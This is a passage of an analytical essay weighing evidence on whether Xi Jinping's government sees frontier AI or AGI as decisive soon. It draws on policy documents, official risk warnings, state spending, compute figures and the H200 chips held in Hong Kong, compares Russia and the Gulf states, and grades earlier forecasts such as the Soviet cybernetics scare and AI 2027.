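That argument removes one piece of evidence against a Chinese AGI program but adds none for one. Much of the evidence for a program depends on translating *tongyong* as AGI wherever it appears. The industry ministry was talking about general-purpose models at its June 2025 meeting, but Jamestown concludes from the meeting that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. Similarly, "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力) in the 2017 plan is an ordinary technical phrase for performing well on data that a model hasn't seen. The AGI reading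 is also hard to disprove, because Jamestown takes Xi's failure to mention AGI in 2018 and 2025 as consistent with an unspoken commitment to it.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Chan thinks Chinese policymakers see AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet, whose value comes from using it throughout the economy. He compares AI+ with the 2015 "Internet+" policy. He writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that the question was who could make the most of it over time.

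He gives two further reasons why the government seems in no hurry. Chinese experts are less sure than American ones that today's methods will soon lead to AGI, and they don't assume that the first country to get there will keep its lead. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone else has shown that it works, as they did with electric vehicles. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate also cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm American policymakers.

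A leadership could also hide its real aim. Chan doubts this because city governments and state institutes use the term AGI openly, and the authorities let founders talk about it all the time. This is decent evidence that AGI is not a forbidden subject, but weaker evidence against a secret program, since a government with such a program might allow the talk to continue because a sudden silence would attract attention. Chan relies more on what Beijing does with chips and data centers than on what it says.

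Chan's article, published in February 2026, and ChinaTalk's debate, held a year earlier, both predate the new five-year plan and the warnings that followed. The plan weakens Chan's claim that official uses of the term mean only general-purpose AI. In July, Xi compared AI with steam, electricity and the internet, which strengthens Chan's broader argument. By September, Thompson reported that experts had become less certain that China was uninterested in AGI, but his evidence for the change came mainly from companies and researchers.

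The general-purpose reading fits the texts better overall. The leadership has accepted AGI as a research direction, but has given it about as much space as swarm intelligence, the coordination of many simple machines, which appears in the same sentence of the plan. No official text gives a date for AGI, although the AI+ plan gives three for adoption. Recognition requires a belief that frontier AI could be decisive *soon*, and that belief doesn't appear in the texts. Chan's reading is still compatible with Xi thinking AI is important for national power, since steam engines were also a general-purpose technology and changed which countries were powerful.

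### What the warnings of 2026 are about

The best evidence for recognition in 2026 comes from leaders' warnings about AI rather than their plans for it. ChinaTalk's believer argues that only people who believe in transformative AI have reason to worry about existential risk. If that is right, a leader who warns that AI could escape human control accepts that it may become very powerful. This argument assumes that the warnings are sincere and are about powerful AI.

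Many official worries about AI concern political control. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the party's hold on power. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that China had also just rejected American fears of human extinction as "fearmongering". Its columnist thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve party control. Existing rules also deal mainly with political content, privacy and bias. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it to the public.

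Arcesati explains that "controllable" (可控) has long had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and independence from foreign suppliers. She thinks "loss of control" in Xi's speech probably refers instead to AI systems that misbehave. Xi tied the danger to the speed of technical progress, which supports her reading. Political control explains the *Qiushi* warning even less well, because that warning concerns models that pursue goals of their own.

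Diplomacy is a better explanation for both texts. Xi spoke at a conference where China was launching the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding signatories included no major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The *Qiushi* essay argues that no country can manage AI's risks alone, and recommends working through the United Nations and the new organization. A threat to human survival makes that argument much stronger. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, says that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share foreign concerns about AI.

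But diplomacy doesn't fully explain what Xi has said about risk. *Qiushi* is written largely for Chinese officials, who are not the people China needs to recruit. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), an English summary of the July speech, keeps his call for human control but omits the sentence about loss of control. That would be odd if the sentence was meant mainly for foreigners, although he did say it in front of many of them. Lu also thinks it was new for a speech to give risk such prominence, since leaders used to leave safety until the end and Xi made it his second point of four.

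The essay copies the passage on "inherent and secondary" risks from Xi's speech almost word for word, including the call for monitoring, warning and emergency systems. The sentence about an intelligence explosion is not in the speech. Qing Yuan or the editors added it, presumably expecting no trouble. That is good evidence that senior party theorists are now allowed to discuss the idea, but much weaker evidence that Xi believes it.

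If a forecaster thought in early 2026 that there was a 20 percent chance that Xi expected very powerful AI soon, and judged that the year's warnings were twice as likely to appear if he did, the estimate should rise to about 33 percent. The 20 percent and the factor of two are both guesses. A factor of two seems reasonable because China's leaders could have issued similar warnings for diplomatic reasons. A factor of ten would require ruling that explanation out.

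The *Qiushi* essay calls for better tools to detect risks, "reasonable" room for companies to experiment and red lines that nobody may cross. It proposes starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, and it does not call for a slowdown. These are mild remedies for a threat to human survival, so the author may not have taken the threat very seriously. But several American AI companies have issued similar warnings while building larger models, so continued development doesn't prove that a warning is insincere. A Chinese leadership that fully believed the essay might still decide that catching up was the safest course.

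## What governments spend on AI, and what that reveals

China's leaders gave up almost nothing by asking officials to "explore" AGI in the 2026 five-year plan. How they allocate money and chips is better evidence of their priorities, since whatever goes into frontier AI is no longer available for other goals. Most published totals, though, combine public with private money and spending on large models with spending on robots, so they need to be interpreted carefully.

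### State funds and bank plans

| Plan | Size | Who provides the money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | The state | Startups in everything from data to self-driving cars |
| Bank of China plan, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | A state bank, partly as loans | AI, robotics, new materials and more |
| Venture capital guidance fund, 2025 | 100 billion yuan | The state | Chips, quantum technology, drugs and AI |
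| National data centers, reported June 2026 | 2 trillion yuan over five years | Unclear, though state telecom companies would run most of them | Linked data centers |
| Computing networks, July 2026 | 4 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030 | Mainly companies | Data centers and the connections between them |

These plans almost certainly overlap, so adding them up would count some data centers more than once. The largest total is also a forecast of company investment. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the economic planner gave the figure while explaining that computing relies mainly on such investment. The spokesperson expected underground pipes for gas, water and heating to attract 5 trillion yuan over the same period.

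Forecasters can also mistake an old spending plan for a new one. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported the 2 trillion yuan plan in June 2026, citing people familiar with it. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) replied that officials had announced the same figure in January 2025. A forecaster who took the June story as evidence that AI had become a higher priority would have been reacting to a decision about a year and a half old.

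The Bank of China's plan averages 200 billion yuan a year, or about $28 billion, in equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Borrowers must repay loans, so a lending target shows less commitment than a budget of the same size. The skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate doubted that cautious state bankers would risk money on AGI research. The believer replied that the bank's chairman had named computing centers in China's eight designated hubs as a priority, so at least some of the money would go to infrastructure that a frontier laboratory could use.

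Of the five plans, the national AI fund comes closest to central government spending on AI alone. Its entire capital is $8.2 billion, less than a single year of the $10 billion a year proposed earlier as a test of prioritization. The fund also invests widely. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) lists the robot makers Galbot and Deep Robotics among its holdings.

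China's spending on chips and electric vehicles shows how much it will spend on technologies it prioritizes. The third round of the state chip fund, at 344 billion yuan, is almost six times the size of the AI fund. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of plans for up to 500 billion yuan in further chip subsidies. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that government support for electric vehicles came to about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, or $15 billion a year, much of it in rebates and tax breaks for buyers. Beijing could afford something similar for frontier AI. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts the country's 2025 science and technology budget at 1.24 trillion yuan, and $10 billion would have been a little over 5 percent of that.

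Even a leader who wanted the existing funds to support frontier research might not get much frontier research from them. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how the 2025 guidance fund puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors usually run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, such as going public by a set date. By the time money from a 20-year national fund reaches a company, the investors may want a return within three to five years. A company making humanoid robots can meet that deadline more easily than a research program with no product, so some of the tilt toward applications probably comes from the funds' design and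 would persist even if Xi changed his mind about AGI.

### Company spending and the American comparison

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending by leading technology companies, 2026 | $140–165 billion | Over $785 billion |
| Data-center capacity, end of 2025 | 28 gigawatts | 52 gigawatts |
| Funds raised by AI startups, first quarter of 2026 | $16.2 billion | About $172 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone |
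| Yearly revenue from AI models | $10.7 billion | About ten times as much at OpenAI and Anthropic |

The first two rows come from a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, which Caixin Global (2026) summarizes. The third comes from The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, which warns that its Chinese and American data are based on different methods.

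An estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group is close to Moody's. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. Rhodium puts China's construction effort at 15 to 20 percent of America's. Its spending total leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is privately held. ByteDance was planning to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Adding the full $70 billion to Rhodium's total would bring China to about 27 percent of Moody's American figure, so the true ratio is probably between a sixth and a quarter.

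Almost all American spending on frontier AI is private. Judged by whether it has a state program, the United States hasn't prioritized frontier AI either, but that doesn't mean Americans doubt its importance. It is unfair to judge China's leaders by this standard unless Chinese companies lack something that the state could supply.

Lack of money may constrain Chinese AI laboratories. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models." Revenue from the AI laboratories in Rhodium's sample covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending, and Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, expects financing to matter more than chips in the long run. Chinese startups also depend heavily on public funds. Wang reports that state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024.

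The shortage of money is better evidence of the leadership's priorities than the shortage of chips. Beijing can't order a factory to make chips as good as Nvidia's next year, but it could pay for DeepSeek's next training run with a small part of its science budget, and it apparently hasn't. However, Liang may not want the supervision that would come with state money, and a government grant wouldn't help him get chips if nobody will sell them to him.

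### How much compute, and for what

China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). That equals about 2.2 million Nvidia H100s if officials rate chips at the usual precision for AI training. The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030. That requires growth of only about 40 percent a year, so either the target is cautious or the ministry isn't planning a rapid buildout.

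Estimates of China's total computing power are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips into H100s by comparing their peak speeds, but peak speed doesn't show how well thousands of chips work together or whether they are in use. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) gives a utilization rate of 71.4 percent for the country's computing facilities. That is far above industry estimates for 2025, when many new centers stood idle. Demand has grown since then, but the official rate also covers more kinds of facility and comes from the ministry responsible for the results.

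The United States has much more AI compute than China. King (2026) projected in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China would own less than 5 percent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026, though renting American chips through the cloud might add more than 60 percent to China's total. Epoch AI, an American research group, found that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

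By Moody's figures and King's estimate, China has more than half of America's data-center capacity but less than a twentieth of its AI compute. This suggests that China has the buildings and electricity but lacks good chips. Much of that data-center capacity runs ordinary websites and business software, so the contrast is less extreme than it looks, but it would still be hard to explain by a lack of interest in AI alone.

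Chinese clusters have grown since 2023, when the industry ministry sought clusters of 1,024 chips in a funding round. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the ministry calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 chips. Yang (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* that in July 2026 the supercomputer maker Sugon exhibited a 100,000-chip system, built entirely from Chinese parts, at a trade fair. At the same fair, Huawei showed a 1,024-chip system rated at one exaflop at a lower precision, so each chip is about half as fast on paper as an H100. No public evidence shows that anyone has trained a leading model on Sugon's machine.

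Nobody publishes the share of Chinese compute that goes to frontier training, but it is probably small. Tencent's managers told investors in November 2026 that their cloud business mainly runs inference, the everyday use of finished models, according to CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). Epoch AI thinks most AI compute worldwide goes to something other than the leading laboratories, so a small share wouldn't make China unusual. But China's total compute is also small, so a small share would leave its laboratories with far less compute for training than American ones have.

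### Disbelief or a shortage of chips

Low spending on frontier training may mean that China's leaders doubt larger models will matter much, or that they want to train them but lack the chips because American export controls have restricted sales since 2022.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's skeptic saw reason for doubt in how China had distributed its AI chips. The country had added more than a million in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small centers. The believer replied that Chinese companies would build large clusters if they had the chips. Official plans now include 100,000-chip clusters, which favors the believer. In DigiChina's forum on the new five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the plan's efforts to pool chips nationally and get more work out of the ones China already has, which she sees as a response to the export controls.

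Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, favor the other explanation. Like Chan, they found Chinese experts unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus.

A leadership could also believe frontier AI is important and still see no need to pay to lead. VandeHei reports that most experts think Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, on a fraction of the investment. If following costs a sixth as much as leading and the gap stays at six months, following is good value unless the first country to build a much stronger system can keep others from catching up.

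While chips are unavailable, a government that doubts the value of frontier training and one that lacks only chips should both spend little. Their behavior should differ once chips go on sale. The government that lacked only chips would probably let its companies buy as many as they can, give the best ones to a few large training clusters, and help laboratories that can't afford them. The government that doubts the value of frontier training would probably let other goals determine how many chips its companies buy and who gets them.

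### The Nvidia chips in Hong Kong

Recent changes in U.S. export policy come close to testing how China responds when it can buy American AI chips. In 2025 the United States banned and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much better than the H20 and useful for training large models. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

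For months Beijing let in almost no Nvidia H200 chips. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin 2026). That month Beijing began telling selected companies that they could buy limited numbers. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) reports that they would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. The first deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle 2026).

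AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large imports. An H200's rated speed is about the same as an H100's, so admitting them all would have raised China's official compute total by roughly a quarter. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, since the price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial market had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

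The chips sitting in storage in Hong Kong are easy to explain if the leadership doesn't expect frontier AI to decide national power within a few years. A leader who did expect that would be unlikely to leave so many useful chips unused while his companies paid triple for smuggled ones.

The second interpretation is that Beijing values frontier AI but worries more about depending on an American supplier. Washington had already banned Nvidia's chips and then lifted the ban, and it could reimpose it after Chinese laboratories had built their systems around the chips. Alibaba's purchases of H200s also take sales from Huawei. Arcesati, who considers self-reliance Beijing's top goal, expected early in 2026 that the government would allow controlled use of foreign chips for advanced tasks while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Beijing's policy in July closely matched her description. On this view,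 Xi could refuse the chips in 2026 even if he were convinced that AI will be decisive in 2035.

These interpretations therefore differ mainly on timing. Self-reliance is a sensible policy for a long contest, but if the contest ends in two years, the better Chinese chips would arrive too late. Beijing's choice is decent evidence that it doesn't expect the contest to end soon, but much weaker evidence that it considers frontier AI unimportant. Recognition, as defined at the start, requires believing both that frontier AI is important and that the contest will end soon.

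The exceptions favor the shortage explanation. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials offered the H200s for training models and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000, or about 9 percent of China's official compute. Analysts told Feng that the aim was to ease a bottleneck in frontier training. This is the closest Beijing is known to have come to meeting the second test of prioritization, an order moving chips to frontier training, but the permits don't meet it because they assigned new chips and took none from existing users. A rule that companies must buy Chinese chips whenever they are good enough would have produced the same exception, even if no official had a view about AGI.

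Holding the chips in Hong Kong may have hurt Chinese laboratories less than it seems. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 H200s under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. A company could still train a model on chips in Malaysia. In November Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting overseas data centers full of Nvidia chips. If that works, refusing the H200s will hurt the laboratories more, so a continued refusal will be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than it was in the summer.

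It is also unclear who made this decision. The industry ministry and the economic planner both want Chinese chipmakers to succeed and could have imposed the limits on their own. A dispute of this size with the United States probably reached Xi, particularly before his November meeting with Trump. But approving a ministry's recommendation would require less thought about AI than starting a program.

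The warnings of 2026 suggested a 33 percent chance that Xi expects very powerful AI soon. If a leader who doesn't expect it is twice as likely to hold back the chips, the decision to hold them back lowers that estimate to 20 percent. If a leader who does expect it is one and a half times as likely to make an exception for training, the exception raises the estimate to about 27 percent. Both factors are guesses, but if they are about right, the chip decisions roughly cancel what the warnings added.

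Chinese companies are now planning for fewer American chips. In early December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that the three companies would redirect part of their planned 2027 Nvidia spending to domestic suppliers. EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026) puts the part Tencent may redirect at up to half, depending on the details of the new American rules. Alibaba told investors that its own chips would fully support training very large models in the first quarter of 2027, though it has an incentive to sound confident. If Chinese chips become plentiful by 2028, as Alibaba and Tencent both expect, a chip shortage will no longer explain low spending on frontier training.

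### Russia

On September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world." Few heads of state had made so strong a claim about AI, and people still quote the line as proof that he saw AI's importance early.

Putin signed a national AI strategy two years later. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank run by his longtime associate Herman Gref, helped draft it. A personalist regime makes this kind of direct route from a leader's associate to national policy possible. The federal AI project that followed had a budget of roughly 30 billion rubles for 2021 to 2024, or about $400 million at the time. Alibaba now spends that much on capital investment every five days.

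By the end of 2021 the Russian search company Yandex had three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them, a respectable number for the time, and both Yandex and Sberbank released chatbots in 2023. But the invasion of Ukraine set Russian companies back. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, and the government estimated that about 100,000 computing specialists left the country in 2022. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024 and became Nebius, which builds AI data centers in the West. In 2025 Nebius signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion, more than 40 times the budget of Russia's federal AI project.

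Russia's AI strategy, revised in 2024, aims to raise the country's supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030. One exaflop is equivalent to between 1,000 and 15,000 H100s, depending on how officials measure it. In November 2025 Putin called dependence on foreign AI unacceptable and ordered a national task force. But a task force can't supply chips, and the 2025 budget had set aside 13.5 trillion rubles for defense.

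Since 2022, Russia can fairly be described as recognizing the importance of AI but lacking the means to pursue it. That description fits the period from 2017 to 2021 less well. Russia could then buy Nvidia's chips, had excellent programmers and held hundreds of billions of dollars in reserves, yet it planned to spend only about $100 million a year on AI. Either Putin didn't believe what he told schoolchildren in his 2017 speech, or he believed it but didn't think it called for much money. A forecaster who relied on that speech in 2017 would have badly overestimated Russian spending on AI, even without the war.

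### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Gulf rulers made much larger commitments. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in October 2017, and its main AI company, G42, dates from 2018. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42. He is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and he heads several state investment funds.

In May 2025 G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has about 11 million people, yet the campus would have almost a fifth of the data-center capacity that all of China had at the end of 2025. Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, the same month. Humain is chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and it plans to build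 about six gigawatts of capacity by 2034. The fund reportedly intends to shift money from giant construction projects in the desert to AI and other industries, which would mean giving up one goal for another.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both depend on American permission. G42, an Emirati company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. By a rough calculation, 35,000 of those chips use about 80 megawatts, less than a tenth of the power planned for Stargate UAE alone. American companies operating in the Gulf can get licenses for more chips, but those companies decide what to run on them.

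The Gulf states also lack leading laboratories. The Emirates have a serious AI research university, and a government institute there released Falcon, which was briefly among the best open-weight models in 2023. Humain has an Arabic model. None of this work is near the frontier, so most of the Gulf's new compute will probably train or run models that Americans designed.

Gulf spending is also ambiguous evidence of what rulers believe. Renting data centers to OpenAI could be a good business for a country with cheap energy and a plan to depend less on oil, whether or not AGI arrives. Hosting American companies gives Washington another reason to protect the host country. Tahnoon may well expect AGI soon, but he could have approved the same campus even if he didn't.

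Short reporting chains seem to have helped the Gulf monarchies commit to AI early. They did not have the same result in Russia, where Putin apparently needed no persuading but still spent little. The Gulf's early commitment also could not produce a frontier laboratory within a few years, because that takes researchers who have trained large models, and most of them work in the United States or China.

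These differences make Xi's beliefs more worth forecasting than the other leaders', because he could do the most if he changed his mind about frontier AI. Putin could do little even if he became convinced that it would be decisive within three years. The Gulf rulers could spend more, but the US government would decide how many chips they got. Xi has capable laboratories and a budget that could support them, and 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending his government's approval.

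## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

Because Xi could do so much if he came to see frontier AI as decisive, Americans have made several predictions since 2024 about when he will. American officials made similar forecasts about Soviet leaders and computers in the 1960s, and we know how those turned out. Researchers have also tried to replace an analyst's intuition with a method for reading an authoritarian government's press. These records help readers judge how far to trust a new forecast about China.

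### The cybernetics scare

The Soviet Academy of Sciences' cybernetics council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in October 1961, just in time for the congress that put cybernetics in the party program. An American reviewer suggested that Khrushchev's threat to "bury" the West might have referred partly to cybernetics. Gerovitch's essay in Baltic Worlds describes how this alarm then spread to the Kennedy administration.

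On October 15, 1962, John Ford, who led a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the defense secretary's house. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the briefing. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject. He said the Communist countries had a joint program to win the Cold War with the help of cybernetics, while the United States had none.

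On October 20, 1962, Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote to Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow "a tremendous advantage". He wrote that "we are finished" if Americans continued to neglect the field, and warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have self-teaching computers managing whole groups of industries.

Schlesinger's forecast was wrong, and it is easier to grade than most because he gave a date and described an outcome. In October 1970 the Politburo rejected most of OGAS, and the Soviet Union had about one computer for every 11 in the United States.

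CIA studies made smaller claims that also proved wrong. A 1964 report suggested that a site had been chosen for the Moscow center of a national economic information system and that architects were drawing up the plans. The institute responsible for designing that system still had neither a computer nor a building of its own. A 1965 report expected regional networks of computer centers by 1967, and a 1966 report counted 350 centers that might become part of a national network. Few had more than one machine, and none was connected to a network. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant, when he visited the Soviet Union in 1964.

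The CIA's analysts were right about what Soviet enthusiasts wanted, but they mistook proposals for government decisions and "computer centers" for working capacity. Published sources contributed to these mistakes because the enthusiasts wrote books and articles, while the officials who opposed them did so in closed reviews. When a technology's opponents within a government argue only in private, outsiders who rely on published sources see only the case for it.

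The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a better assessment on November 1, 1962, 12 days after Schlesinger's memorandum, in a letter to Walter Heller, Kennedy's chief economic adviser. He thought Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American corporations were already doing collectively. Schlesinger took the matter to the president the same month, and Wiesner set up the expert panel on which Arrow served.

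Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also worked with the panel, later recalled the temptation to exaggerate. If the panel had called the Soviet program dangerous, he wrote, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. The panel instead reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". The Pentagon's research agency still funded AI at MIT generously from 1963, and it later built the ARPANET. Gerovitch thinks the scare helped to interest officials in how people and computers could work together, though the head of the agency's program had cared about that for years. The false alarm about a Soviet network may therefore have contributed a little to the creation of the ARPANET.

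### Three predictions about China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027. He wrote that if and when the Chinese Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, it would make extraordinary efforts to compete. He expected an all-out race by the end of the decade, or a war if things went badly.

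Most of Aschenbrenner's forecast can't be judged yet, because he didn't say when China's leadership would recognize the importance of frontier AI, and his claim about extraordinary efforts applies only after it does. So far, China's spending on frontier AI has not been extraordinary compared with what it spent on chips and electric vehicles.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI its leading recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts for AI and data-center companies and give the work the highest defense priority. The recommendation wasn't itself a forecast, but much of the case for it depended on China being in the race to AGI, as one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters it was. The report's evidence on China was mostly about AI in general, and critics soon pointed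 out that it documented no Chinese program to build AGI. ChinaTalk reviewed the evidence a few months later and found no clear sign that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon. A secret program is still possible, but the claim had little support as a description of China in 2024, and nothing made public since has vindicated it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was much more specific. It is a scenario of the next few years with invented company names, and its mid-2026 chapter is called "China Wakes Up". In that chapter, China's general secretary prefers factories to software and has avoided a big AI push. Hawks in the party convince him that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer, and he commits fully. Chinese AI companies start sharing their research, and over the following year their best researchers merge into one group under the leading company, "DeepCent".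 The state builds the group a secure site with a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

| Claim for mid-2026 | Evidence by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Most experts give the same figure | Right |
| China has the equivalent of 3 million H100s, 12% of the world's AI compute | About 2.2 million by the official count, and one estimate puts China below 5% of the American total | Too high |
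| The general secretary commits fully to an AI push | New warnings about AI and a phrase about AGI in the five-year plan, but no known program | Apparently wrong |
| Nationalization of AI research begins | MiniMax has listed its shares and DeepSeek is preparing to | Apparently wrong |
| Nearly half of China's AI compute and over 80% of new chips go to one group | Rival companies still buy and run their own chips | Wrong |
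| A secure site goes up at Tianwan | No public sign of one | Probably wrong |
| Chinese spies plan to steal an American model | Any such plan would be secret | Can't be checked |

DeepSeek's case is less clear than the table suggests. In early 2025 its parent company provided all its money, but Forkast reports that it now has state-backed investors, which is a step toward state involvement. However, DeepSeek also aims to start trading in Shanghai in the second quarter of 2027, and a government about to merge it with its rivals would have little reason to let it sell shares to the public first.

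A scenario this detailed is bound to get some things wrong, and Kokotajlo and colleagues called much of theirs guesswork. Five independent details that were each 60 percent likely would all come true only about 8 percent of the time. It is fairer to grade the central claim, that China's leader would commit fully by about the middle of 2026, and he apparently didn't. That date is a little uncertain. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, summarized it in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and described China as waking up around early 2027. By that version, the forecast has a few months left.

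Kokotajlo and colleagues were right about how far behind Chinese models would be, and their account of a leader who prefers manufacturing fits the evidence about Xi reasonably well. Their account of what would change his mind is weaker. In their chapter, a warning reaches the leader, he believes it, and he reorganizes the industry, all within a few sentences, although each of those steps could have failed.

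### Mirror-imaging, interests and talk

*AI 2027* describes a China that wants every chip it can get, so it smuggles chips, buys weakened American ones and makes its own. A reader of the scenario would be most surprised that, once Washington allowed sales of the much better H200, Beijing kept most of them out, including chips in Hong Kong.

Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the error of assuming that a foreign leader will see a situation as the forecaster would. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a clear example from a Washington event in spring 2025, where Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not destabilized relations with China more. He said that if he were Xi and heard what American laboratories were saying, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel mostly left the question unanswered. A plausible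 answer is that Xi doesn't believe the laboratories, or that he believes what they say about AI's economic effects but not about how soon they will come.

Rinehart himself thought China was racing to adopt AI and cared much less about AGI. He cited a report that most delegates to the 2024 session of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. The AI+ plan has since supported his view, though the warnings of 2026 have complicated it. He and ChinaTalk's skeptic have been more accurate than the people who expected a race to AGI.

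They don't deserve much credit for this, because "nothing dramatic will happen" is usually a safe prediction. If China had a 10 percent chance each year of starting a national frontier AI program, there would be an 84 percent chance of seeing no program in the 20 months since *AI 2027* came out. If the yearly chance were 50 percent, that figure would be 31 percent. The absence of a program so far therefore favors the lower rate by a little under three to one, which is some evidence but not conclusive. Stalin also suddenly gave the atomic bomb priority after almost three quiet years.

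Many of the forecasters had something to gain from being believed. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm that bets on AGI. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and OpenAI benefits when Washington treats its data centers as a national priority. People who doubt the race have interests and causes too. Rinehart used his reading of China to argue that Americans pay too much attention to AGI research and regulation. None of this makes a forecast wrong, but a claim deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of the person making it, as the conclusion of Simon's panel did.

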